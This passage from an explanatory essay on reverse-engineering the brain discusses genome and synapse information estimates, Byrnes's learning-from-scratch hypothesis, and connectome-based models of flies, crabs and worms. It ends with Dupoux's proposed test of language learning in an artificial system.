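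*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, published in 2023, gives a lower range of 1.9 to 3.4 bits per dendritic spine, the small bump on which such a synapse sits. The table applies the lowest and highest of these values to the brain's 100 trillion synapses.

| Quantity | Bits | Storage | Compared with the genome's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a language, Mollica and Piantadosi | 12.5 million | 1.5 MB | 480 times smaller |
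| Human memory, Landauer | 1 billion | 125 MB | 6 times smaller |
| Genome, upper limit, Lillicrap and Kording | 6 billion | 750 MB | the same |
| Synapse strengths at 1.9 bits each | 190 trillion | 24 TB | 32,000 times larger |
| Synapse strengths at 4.7 bits each | 470 trillion | 59 TB | 78,000 times larger |

Extrapolating from 17 pairs of synapses in rats to a whole human brain is a big step. The last two rows also describe capacity rather than learned content, and 59 terabytes of storage may contain mostly duplicates or noise. The memory-based and synapse-based estimates differ by a factor of at least 190,000, so nobody can say with confidence how much learned content there is to read.

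The genome is too small to contain a list of the brain's connections. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 37 bits, which *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024) rounds up to 5 bytes. Listing the target of each of 100 trillion synapses would therefore take 500 terabytes. The genome must instead contain rules for growing the connections, and experience or chance must determine many of the details.

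### Short programs can be hard to understand

The genome holds at most 750 megabytes, but that doesn't make it readable, since that much data would fill about 250,000 pages of ordinary text. Even if the brain's learning algorithm took up only one page, it might still be hard to understand.

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave an example of this problem in a 2020 post, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. A Turing machine is a simple kind of program that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a small table of rules. The busy beaver problem asks how long such a machine can run if it eventually stops. When Byrnes wrote the post, nobody knew the answer even for machines with five internal states and two symbols.

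The rule table of a five-state machine has ten entries. Each entry either stops the machine or specifies one of two symbols to write, one of two directions to move and one of five states to enter next. That makes 21 options per entry and 21¹⁰ possible tables, so 44 bits can identify any one of them. Researchers had long suspected that the longest run that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps. To prove it, they had to show that every machine still running after that many steps would never stop.

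An online collaboration had narrowed the problem to about 30 machines by the time *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) proved that one of the two hardest never stops. The collaboration completed the proof that year and used software to check every step. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (bbchallenge Collaboration, 2025) credits separate contributors for several machines that needed individual attention.

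So people did eventually understand these programs well enough to answer one question about them. This took the combined work of many people, although each program was more than 100 million times smaller than the genome's limit. Byrnes had been careful not to claim that nobody would ever understand them.

Evolved systems may be especially hard to read. Byrnes's 2020 post describes a 1996 experiment in which the engineer Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit performed a task that seemed impossible with only 37 logic gates. It relied on unintended physical effects and behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Engineers usually write training code that colleagues can follow, whereas natural selection favours whatever works. This weakens the analogy at the centre of Lillicrap and Kording's argument, because the short programs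 that people understand so well were written by people.

A large amount of content can also be easy to read. A telephone directory is hard to compress, but anyone can look up a number in it. The facts about balloons are arbitrary too, and each one fits in a short sentence. Learned content would be manageable if people could find each piece and read it separately. Researchers would have to test by experiment whether trained networks break down this way, because they can't infer it from the networks' size.

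Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, reviewed networks that recognise images. She agrees that labels such as "face detector" miss much of what these networks do, but she thinks more compact accounts should be possible. She cites a study in which researchers could predict up to 95 per cent of a network's weights from the other 5 per cent. In other work, networks performed as well as before with only a fraction of their weights.

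These results show that a list of weights contains a lot of redundancy, but not that anyone can understand what remains, since 5 per cent of 10 million weights is still half a million numbers. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers had cut image-recognition networks down to about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people still could not read them. Lindsay adds that a description of the training method leaves out the training data. Explaining how a network came to know about balloons takes both the training code and the million or so pictures it learned from. She asks whether a much smaller set of statistics could replace the pictures.

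The case for studying learning first therefore depends less on size than on what people have managed to understand so far. They already understand many learning algorithms, but in 2019 they understood very little of what trained networks had learned. This is a good reason to start with the algorithm, but it does not show that the learned content will remain hard to understand.

### Copying what a circuit does

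Byrnes also thinks a team should look for something simpler than the full workings of the brain, but he differs on what the team needs to understand. He argues that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary code that does the same thing, even though they may never understand how the neurons do it. Researchers have struggled for decades to explain the circuit that drives a crab's stomach, but a programmer can produce a steady rhythm with a single line of code.

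Byrnes reasons that animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so if a circuit helps an animal, those regularities should explain how. The biology may be far messier than that explanation. A neuron probably has dozens of minor physical effects besides its main signal, and evolution may have put some of them to use. Byrnes suspects that removing glial cells, the brain cells that are not neurons, would disrupt many of the brain's computations. He also suspects that if glia had never existed, evolution would have produced a circuit that did the same job without them. He admits that he knows very little about glia.

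In Marr's terms, Byrnes wants a computational account of the circuit and is willing to supply his own algorithm and hardware. This works only if the team can tell which of the circuit's effects are useful, and Koene raised a similar difficulty about testing brain models. Byrnes thinks the difficulty is smaller for human intelligence because we already know what the program should do, such as hold conversations and invent technology. In a worm with 100 neurons, by contrast, some detail of a neuron might matter only in a situation that arises once every five generations. He therefore expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the worm's.

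One reader objected that this compares two different things, the algorithms of a human brain and the molecular details of a worm. Byrnes partly accepts the point in a clarification to the post, where he writes that he is comparing an explanation of some chosen behaviours with an explanation of everything a nervous system evolved to do. On that basis, the human case is easier because the question is narrower, and explaining how a worm steers towards food could be a reasonable project too.

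Taken literally, Byrnes's claim also applies to circuits a brain forms through learning. The neurons that help a chess player spot a weak king are useful, so by his claim people should be able to understand and rewrite what they do. But nobody in 2019 could have rewritten a trained Go network in this way, and Byrnes now doubts that people could read all the learned content of a brain-like AGI. His argument is more convincing for the general-purpose machinery of learning, to which he mainly applies it. His gut feeling is that people already vaguely understand that machinery, but he acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect the work to take centuries.

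### How much is there before learning?

The learning algorithm will be easier to recover if it makes up most of what the brain starts with. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026) defends the estimate that more than 90 per cent of the brain learns from scratch. The cortex and the striatum, a region deep in the brain, make up about 80 per cent of its volume, and the cerebellum, at the back, makes up another 10 per cent. Byrnes compares these regions to a memory system, which isn't useful until it has stored something.

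This does not make them a blank slate, because the genes would still provide the rules for learning, the rules for turning stored information into action, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns. Byrnes says the hypothesis would still be true even if 50,000 parts of the cortex ran 50,000 completely different learning algorithms. A team studying such a brain would have an enormous amount of code to recover and understand. Even if the hypothesis is true, then, the starting program is readable only if the algorithms are few or simple.

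Byrnes gives two reasons to think they are. First, cortical tissue is fairly similar throughout, although different areas deal with vision, language, movement and planning. One learning algorithm with different inputs and training signals could explain this, just as engineers train transformers to produce text, images or robot commands. Second, he points out that people invented quantum mechanics, which is nothing like the problems their ancestors faced. He can see how a learner might do this using general facts, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things, but he finds it hard to believe that a tangle of special-purpose tricks could.

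Some complexity would remain, since researchers have distinguished 180 areas in the human cortex and their arrangement may matter. Byrnes replies that a team could copy the arrangement from published maps, and that an AGI might not need all of it, since some infants recover fully from brain damage.

His best physical evidence for learning from scratch comes from granule cells, tiny neurons that combine incoming signals in many different ways. An adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, so the genome could hardly specify each connection, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of similar cells. If each cell combines a random set of signals, later stages have to learn which combinations are useful. This supports the hypothesis for circuits that contain such cells, but parts of the cortex lack them.

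Experiments on newborns are harder to interpret. Some researchers report that the cortex does not control the eyes or limbs at birth. Others have claimed that newborns stick out their tongues to imitate adults, but flashing lights and bursts of music also make them do it. Learning may also begin before birth, and a three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the brain and behaviour. This is weak support, because a resourceful author can use a flexible theory to explain a great deal. He has also had to revise the hypothesis, removing a region called the pallidum that he had included in an early version.

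Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker to reject the hypothesis, along with Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a kind of probabilistic program. In their tradition, evolution has equipped the mind with mechanisms specialised for particular kinds of problem. If they are right, a team would have to recover both a general learning rule and whatever innate knowledge or structure lets a child learn so quickly about objects, people and language. Linguists have argued most about whether syntax is innate, but syntax accounted for only about 700 bits of the total in Mollica and Piantadosi's calculation. They suggest that any innate help specific to language probably concerns the meanings of words.

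Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. Animals are born with highly structured wiring, which allows them to learn very fast. Since the genome is too small to list the connections, it must contain a compressed version of them, a restriction Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck". *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a 2024 paper that develops the idea, describes learning as a loop inside the slower loop of evolution. The genome's small size pushes evolution towards simple, reusable circuit patterns. A team might find such patterns easier to read than the full wiring, though the earlier warning about compressed networks also applies.

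Many of the clearest examples of innate behaviour fit both views. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) mentions mice that react to a looming shape and newly hatched turtles that head for the sea. Byrnes accepts that mice have this reaction from birth, but he places the circuit in the brainstem, which is outside the 90 per cent. He criticises Zador for discussing the brain as a whole without considering that the cortex and brainstem may differ. To refute Byrnes, researchers would need to find useful behaviour that the cortex controls and the animal has had no chance to learn.

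### What trains the learner?

In Byrnes's scheme, the brain has a learning subsystem, which starts from scratch, and a steering subsystem, made up mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. *Two subsystems* compares the contents of the steering subsystem to "business logic", the parts of commercial software that implement particular requirements, such as attaching an extra form to tax returns from California. The equivalent in an animal might specify which muscles to contract in order to vomit.

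Byrnes is much less confident that people can find neat explanations for this part of the brain. Evolution might have kept an instinct because it helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in only 499 others. There might be no simple account of what that instinct is for, or even of exactly what the circuit computes.

Byrnes thinks most of these details are unnecessary for someone who only wants to build an AGI. The program would probably need a curiosity drive, at least early in training. It might also need something to direct its attention to human speech and activity, and some signals to help set up the learning subsystem. It would not need hunger or a fear of spiders. He argues that it would not need human social instincts either, since people with very unusual social instincts can still be highly intelligent. A program without them might behave very differently from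 a person, which matters when the team decides whether to run it.

The researcher Adam Marblestone argues in an essay for *Asterisk* magazine that the steering subsystem is the part of the brain most worth studying. He divides modern AI into three parts: architectures, learning rules, and the training signals that define what a system should learn. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two but have explored only a few kinds of training signal. The brain may use hundreds or thousands of kinds, which evolution has adapted to each species. These signals could explain why beavers are interested in sticks and human babies in faces.

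Lillicrap and Kording recommended studying all these ingredients of learning together. Marblestone's division gives the team a reason to prefer one of them, but his claim that AI researchers have mastered learning rules is questionable. He himself notes that current AI systems, unlike brains, cannot keep learning after training, so the brain's learning rules may still be useful to engineers.

Several findings suggest that the brain's training signals are elaborate. Marblestone cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He reads this as a sign that much of the brain's detailed evolved design is there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, and these signal to different compartments of the fly's main learning centre. In young songbirds,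 dopamine neurons respond according to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird.

The same evidence suggests that this part of the brain will be hard to read. The steering subsystem has many specialised cell types, as we would expect if it consisted of many separate rules with no common principle. The training signals may be both the most valuable thing to recover, as Marblestone argues, and the hardest to explain, as Byrnes argues.

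The steering subsystem also depends on what the rest of the brain has learned. A person may feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, although no gene could specify the idea of a scientist. Marblestone describes a proposal by Byrnes that the brain contains "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions from the thoughts that precede them. A circuit that first predicts a baby's laughter during peekaboo could later respond to jokes. If this is correct, a team that had read every innate rule would still not know what an adult brain finds rewarding.

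Marblestone says the theory is far from confirmed in its details, and that it may contribute little to AI safety if large language models reach general intelligence without a brain-like design. He thinks testing it properly would require some very large brain-mapping projects, and probably more than a few years of work after that.

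## Building a working model from a wiring diagram

To build a working model of a nervous system, a team maps the connections, gives each cell its electrical properties, fits the values it could not measure, runs the model and compares it with the living animal. Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of any mammal's brain, so the best evidence on how much a team must understand to build such a model comes from crabs, worms and flies.

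### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled the brain of an adult fruit fly in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Their design is so simple that what they knew is easy to separate from what they guessed.

The connections came from FlyWire, a wiring diagram that took 33 person-years of human proofreading, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The model uses about 127,400 of its neurons and 50 million synapses. To decide whether each neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours, Shiu and colleagues used software that predicts which chemical messenger the neuron releases. They counted GABA and glutamate as inhibitory and the other messengers as excitatory, including dopamine and serotonin, which in a real brain can also change how cells respond to other signals.

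They simplified the cells much more. Every neuron in the model obeys the same two equations, whatever its shape or type, with constants from earlier studies of flies:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input it has recently received. When an excitatory neuron spikes, it raises g in each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. An inhibitory neuron lowers g by the same amount. The voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and the neuron spikes if its voltage reaches −45. By these equations, one spike through one excitatory synapse raises the voltage by about 0.04 millivolts at most. A resting neuron therefore spikes only if roughly 160 excitatory synapses each deliver a spike together, or if fewer synapses deliver repeated spikes in quick succession.

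The team fitted only one number, 0.275. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 reached about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the tube a fly feeds through. To set the number, the team already had to know which neurons sense sugar, which one moves the proboscis, and that the sugar-sensing neurons should activate it.

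The model's behavior depended on the wiring. With the real connections, activating the sugar neurons at that rate made MN9 fire in every run. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

To test the model against living flies, the team used optogenetics, which involves genetically modifying neurons so that light can switch them on or off. They activated 106 types of neuron one at a time and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause extension, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 caused extension. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 87 per cent. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiment. Without the screen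 of 106 types, the figure falls to 84 per cent.

Some of the successful predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons, the Ir94e neurons, draws flies towards weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. It also predicted that bitter-sensing neurons would block that response completely. Experiments confirmed these predictions.

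The team could also explain some of the failures. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but does nothing in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, Scapula, which inhibits a third, Roundup, which helps to activate MN9. In a live fly, Phantom may silence Scapula and so release Roundup from inhibition. Every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so Scapula has no activity for Phantom to suppress. Another neuron, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that the model leaves out. The team found that disabling a gene in Usnea that is needed to make neuropeptides had the same effect on feeding as silencing the neuron.

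Shiu and colleagues could trace these errors without a theory of how the fly decides to eat, because years of experiments had already shown what many of the feeding neurons do. Koene thinks a team needs this kind of knowledge for validation. But Shiu's team tested only feeding and antennal grooming, two behaviours with well-studied circuits. Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding simulation, and that the model did not fly, socialise or learn.

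### The same rhythm from different circuits

If a team fits many numbers instead of one, different combinations may give the same correct output. The best-known example comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Researchers have long known how these neurons connect.

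In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) used a model that reduces the circuit to three cells. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes the model's layout, in which seven inhibitory synapses join the cells. Prinz and her colleagues took a few versions of each cell and a few strengths for each synapse, and simulated all of the more than 20 million combinations. About 450,000 of them, or roughly 2 per cent, produced a realistic pyloric rhythm.

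Requiring the correct rhythm ruled out 98 per cent of the candidates but still left hundreds of thousands, and these were not all small variations on one design. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, which studies a version of the circuit with 31 adjustable numbers, notes that similar activity can come from vastly different cell and synapse properties. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports the same pattern in a more abstract model with 15 adjustable numbers. Among circuits whose cells fired in the same order with similar timing, seven of the 15 numbers ranged over more than 94 per cent of the values the researchers allowed, so one could infer very little from the rhythm alone about any of the seven.

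Real crabs also appear to have no single correct set of values, so this is probably not just a sign that the models are too loose. In a talk at the 27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting, Marder (2018) said that many of the important properties vary two- to sixfold in experiments on real animals. She concluded that each animal has its own working set of values, which can change during its life. The crabs all keep their rhythm through large changes in temperature, acidity and potassium, but under extreme conditions it breaks down in ways that reveal the differences between animals.

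A team that wants to model a typical crab therefore doesn't have to find one correct set of values. It could still fail if it averages measurements from many crabs, since the average of several working circuits may not work. A team that wants to copy one particular crab needs that animal's own values. If either team tests its model only under normal conditions, it might not discover that the model breaks down under conditions a real crab can handle. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* therefore recommends disturbing the circuit. For example, injecting current into one cell can shift the timing of the others and reveal how strongly the cells are connected.

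### Letting the task choose the numbers

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to work out the numbers missing from a wiring diagram by using knowledge of what the circuit does. Its model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

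The fly's eye consists of hundreds of nearly identical units, so the team mapped the wiring in small regions and repeated it across the field of view. They assumed that all neurons of one type share the same electrical properties, and that between the same two types, a connection with ten synapses is twice as strong as one with five. These assumptions reduced the unknowns from more than a million to 734: two for each cell type and one for each kind of connection.

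The team set the 734 numbers by showing the model film clips and training it, much as engineers train any artificial network, until a small decoding network could read the direction and speed of movement from the model's activity. The decoder received only one instant of activity at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The team did not fit any of the numbers to recordings of neural activity, and compared the model's neurons with results from 26 earlier studies only after training.

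The researchers trained 50 models with identical wiring. Among the ten that did the task best, the typical prediction of whether a cell type responds to light or to dark was correct for all 32 types where experiments had established the answer. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect motion. Accurate predictions required both the detailed wiring and training on the task. Models with the full wiring but random values for the other parameters predicted responses to light and dark well but directions of motion poorly. Models trained on the task but given only which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly.

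Even so, the 50 models did not all work the same way. One subtype of motion detector, T4c, responds to upward movement in real flies. It did so in one group of models, but in another it responded to downward movement, and in a third it had no preferred direction. The group that matched real flies had the lowest average error on the task, but only slightly, at 5.297 compared with 5.316 and 5.357. In the models with the reversed preference, two cells that feed into T4c had also swapped roles, so the one that should respond to light responded to dark and vice versa. A team that judged only the accuracy of the motion estimates could easily have chosen a model with the wrong mechanism.

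A single measurement in a live fly, of the direction of motion T4c prefers, would have prevented this mistake. In the models where T4c preferred upward motion, the two input cells also had their correct roles.

Lappalainen and colleagues also asked when a wiring diagram is likely to be enough. As stand-ins for brains, they built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits and whose activity they knew. They then tried to reconstruct that activity from each network's connections and task. When only 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, the reconstructed activity matched the original well, with a median correlation of 0.85. At 80 per cent, the correlation fell to 0.38 because there were more connection strengths to guess. With rough measurements of those strengths, it exceeded 0.9 at every density. Real brains are sparsely connected, which makes reconstruction easier. Zanichelli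 and colleagues report that only about 0.01 per cent of the possible pairs of neurons in the fly's brain form synapses.

The method depends on knowing what the circuit is for, which in Marr's terms means having at least part of a computational theory. Vision researchers can describe the task of detecting motion precisely enough to train a network on it, but nobody can yet describe what most of the human cortex does that precisely.

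### One wiring diagram, two behaviours

A circuit of two neurons is enough to show why wiring can leave behaviour undecided. Suppose neurons A and B inhibit each other, and each also receives a steady input of 10. At every step, each neuron's new firing rate is

new rate = gain × (10 − the other neuron's rate)

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 10 counted as 10. The gain, which describes how strongly a cell responds to its input, does not appear in a wiring diagram. The table starts with A fully active and B silent, and compares a pair of cells with a gain of 0.5 with a pair whose gain is 2.

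| Step | A (gain 0.5) | B (gain 0.5) | A (gain 2) | B (gain 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Eventually | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10 | 0 |

With low gain, the cells settle at the same firing rate, and the circuit loses track of which one started out active. With high gain, whichever cell started out active stays on and the other stays off, so the circuit has a one-bit memory. The connections and their strengths are the same in both cases.

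Suppose a researcher can record only A and sees the sequence 10, 5, 5, 3.75. At step 1, A's rate is its gain times 10, so its gain must be 0.5. At step 3, A's rate of 3.75 is half the difference between 10 and B's rate one step earlier, so B must have been firing at 2.5. B reached that rate when A was at 5, so B's gain is 2.5 divided by 5, or 0.5. The researcher has found both missing gains and B's activity without recording B, but needed the wiring diagram to show that B exists and how it affects A.

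Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the same problem in much larger simulated circuits. They treated one network as the brain and trained a second, with the same connections and connection strengths, to reproduce its activity. The second network had to learn the properties of the individual cells. The wiring often constrained the activity only weakly. Networks could do what they were trained to do while most of their neurons behaved differently from the originals.

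Recording from some of the neurons largely removed the ambiguity. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* summarises the theoretical result as showing that one wiring diagram allows many kinds of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can determine which is right. In Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's analysis, the number of neurons that must be recorded depends mainly on how many independent patterns the circuit's activity contains, and much less on how many neurons the circuit has. If thousands of neurons rise and fall together in a few patterns, recording a few well-chosen neurons may be enough.

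This is encouraging for teams that can map a whole brain but record only part of it. But the simulations were easier than the real problem in one respect, because the second network started with the right kind of equations and lacked only the values. If a real neuron releases neuropeptides and the model has no term for them, no choice of values will correct the error. *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) also describes realistic models of spiking networks as underdetermined, even when they include the best available connection data.

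### Why the worm still resists

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. In 2011, the volunteer project OpenWorm began trying to simulate the whole animal. Forty years after the diagram appeared, nobody has a model that does everything the worm does, including finding food, avoiding harmful chemicals, sleeping and learning from experience.

The wiring diagram itself is part of the problem. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the 1986 diagram combined images of several worms. Later researchers mapped individual worms and found that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between worms. Nobody knows how much these differences matter.

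The worm's neurons are also hard to describe. Most of them probably send signals that vary smoothly in strength rather than spikes, and researchers have directly measured the electrical properties of only a few. OpenWorm's builders filled many of the gaps with values from other species.

The wiring diagram also leaves out some signals. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring would not predict, because neurons also communicate through chemicals that spread outside synapses, such as neuropeptides. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

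To fit the missing values, a team would like to record every neuron while the worm behaves normally. The best recordings capture about half the neurons when the worm is held still and less than a third when it can move. Schons explains that a crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its width every second, while its body bends into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. A fly or fish that tolerates having its head fixed under a microscope can be easier to record, even though its brain is hundreds of times larger.

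The most complete attempt so far is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It has detailed models of 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel, and a soft virtual body with 96 muscles. In OpenWorm, signals went only from the brain to the body, but in BAAIWorm the body's movements also change what the worm senses, which affects its brain. The virtual worm zigzags towards food much as real worms do. However, the team checked only five neurons against direct electrical recordings and assigned the others values according to their function. Software then adjusted the synapses until the neurons' activity was correlated as it is in real worms, but each synapse did not have to match its known chemical messenger. Given the results from the crab, we can't assume that the fitted model works by the same mechanism as the real worm.

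Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained ordinary artificial neural networks to predict what the worms' neurons would do next, without trying to model the biology. The best networks were accurate for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, from the rate at which more data improved the networks, that accurate predictions over about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

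Critics of brain emulation often point to the worm, and Schons replies that the obstacle there is a lack of data, not computing power. That seems right, since an ordinary computer can easily run 302 model neurons, but it doesn't explain why researchers spent so long without the right data. They could not know in advance that signals outside the synapses would matter so much, and nothing in the wiring diagram indicated it. The worm may also be unusually hard to model because it relies heavily on these signals and few of its neurons work like the spiking cells of larger animals. The simple rules that worked fairly well for the fly's feeding circuit may therefore not suit it.

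Haspel and colleagues (2023) proposed systematically activating or silencing every neuron in the worm to find out how each responds to its inputs. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments.

### Putting the fly's brain in a body

Controlling a body is a harder test of a model than making the right motor neuron fire, because every movement changes the model's sensory input. Two groups have built detailed virtual flies. NeuroMechFly has 65 body segments, and its 2024 version can follow a scent while avoiding obstacles. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built one with 67 segments that walks, flies through winding trenches and makes rapid turns in the air.

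Neither body is controlled by a complete fly brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an artificial network to imitate the paths of real flies, and its connections are not based on a fly's wiring. NeuroMechFly comes closer in one experiment, in which the virtual fly follows another fly and uses the motion-detecting model of Lappalainen and colleagues to process what it sees. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the controllers in both projects as simple compared with the best brain models.

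A video of a virtual fly that walks convincingly is therefore weak evidence that anyone has emulated a fly's brain, because a trained controller can do the walking alone. A team that claims its wiring diagram controls the fly could repeat the shuffling test that Shiu and colleagues used. If the fly walks just as well with scrambled connections, the wiring contributes nothing to the walk. The team should also explain how it turns particular neurons' activity into movement, since a programmer can build much of the walking skill into that step.

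FlyWire covers only the brain. The circuits that move the legs and wings are mostly in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and the neurons that carry commands to the cord are incomplete in FlyWire. This is one reason Shiu and colleagues chose feeding, whose circuit lies entirely inside the mapped region. In 2025 Berg and colleagues released a wiring diagram of about 166,000 neurons that covers both the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. This diagram removes one of the main obstacles to a model that runs from the senses to the legs.

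### How far each species has come

Zanichelli and colleagues compared five species and rated existing models on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all ten, and some of the features they looked for were missing from every model. The table combines their findings with a few details from Schons.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Recordings of single neurons | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
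| *C. elegans* | About 300 | Complete, from about ten animals | About half the neurons at once | Crawl and steer towards food |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | More than 70,000 neurons, about once a second | Hold position in moving water, reproduce a circuit for eye position |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Roughly the top third of the brain | Reproduce feeding, grooming and motion-detecting circuits |
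| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Up to a million neurons | Imitate small regions, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully corrected | Tiny regions in hospital patients | Run at full scale with guessed wiring |

One of the more encouraging results comes from the zebrafish. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of a single larva, including those that hold its eyes steady, and built a very simple model from the connections. The model predicted how strongly different groups of neurons would respond to eye position. Its predictions agreed with recordings from 20 other fish, so at least for this circuit, one animal's wiring was a good guide to neural activity in others of its species.

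In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated the human brain's 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. Schons notes that they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The project shows that computers can nearly handle the scale, but it provides little evidence about whether a correctly wired model would think.

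Mapping is becoming cheaper much faster than recording. In a 2023 report, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain could take up to 17 years, and that proofreading alone could cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks that better microscopes, coloured protein labels and automatic proofreading could cut the project to about five years and $100 million. Recording cannot improve in the same way because it needs a living, intact brain, whereas mapping uses dead tissue that researchers can slice and image for as long as they like.

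Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want teams to map and record the same small animals in full, then learn from them how a neuron's structure and molecules predict its behaviour. A mouse team could apply the resulting rules to neurons it had mapped but never recorded. But the rules would come from worms, flies and fish, and nobody has yet tested whether such rules hold in a mammal.

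## Testing whether the program learns language

If a team believes it has recovered the human brain's learning algorithm, an obvious test is whether the program can learn a first language, because people do this and other animals do not. Apes raised among people have learned many signs, but none has mastered grammar. Children learn Turkish or Chinese depending on what the people around them speak, so the particular language can't come from their genes. They need only a few years and very little teaching. Psychologists have also charted the stages in detail, so the team can compare the program with children at every age.

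A program that failed to learn language might still contain much of the right algorithm. Even a perfect copy of a chimpanzee's learning algorithm would fail. If Byrnes is right that the cortex works in much the same way in squirrels and people, the team could have recovered the cortex's algorithm correctly but left out whatever makes babies attend to speech.

### Dupoux's roadmap

In *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux (2016) proposed building a system that learns a language from an infant's input and makes the same progress as an infant. He hoped it would show how babies start learning a language. Linguists identify the sounds of a language from pairs of words such as "light" and "right", which suggests that a baby must know some words before it can learn the sounds. But people recognise words by their sounds, which suggests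 that the baby must learn the sounds first.

He also wanted to explain why children progress at such similar rates even though some hear ten times as much speech as others. Babies begin babbling between 6 and 10 months. If the start of babbling depended directly on the amount of speech they heard, and some babies began at 6 months, others would begin at 5 years.

Dupoux required such a system to work at full scale, learn from realistic data, and take the same tests as people. He insisted on scale because ideas that work on small problems often fail on large ones. For example, according to one popular theory, infants discover vowels and consonants by noticing which sounds cluster together. Programs based on this theory succeeded with tidy measurements of a few sounds. But when researchers gave a similar program continuous speech, it found fragments about 30 milliseconds long, much shorter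 than a typical vowel or consonant.

Realistic data means recordings of what a child hears and sees, without labels or transcripts. Programs that can split a perfect transcript of speech sounds into words fail badly on real recordings. A transcript can also make learning harder, because it leaves out the rhythm and melody that may help a child find the boundaries between phrases. The program also has to work out which signals belong to the language. For example, clicks are consonants in some languages but just noises in others, and in a deaf family the language is signed.

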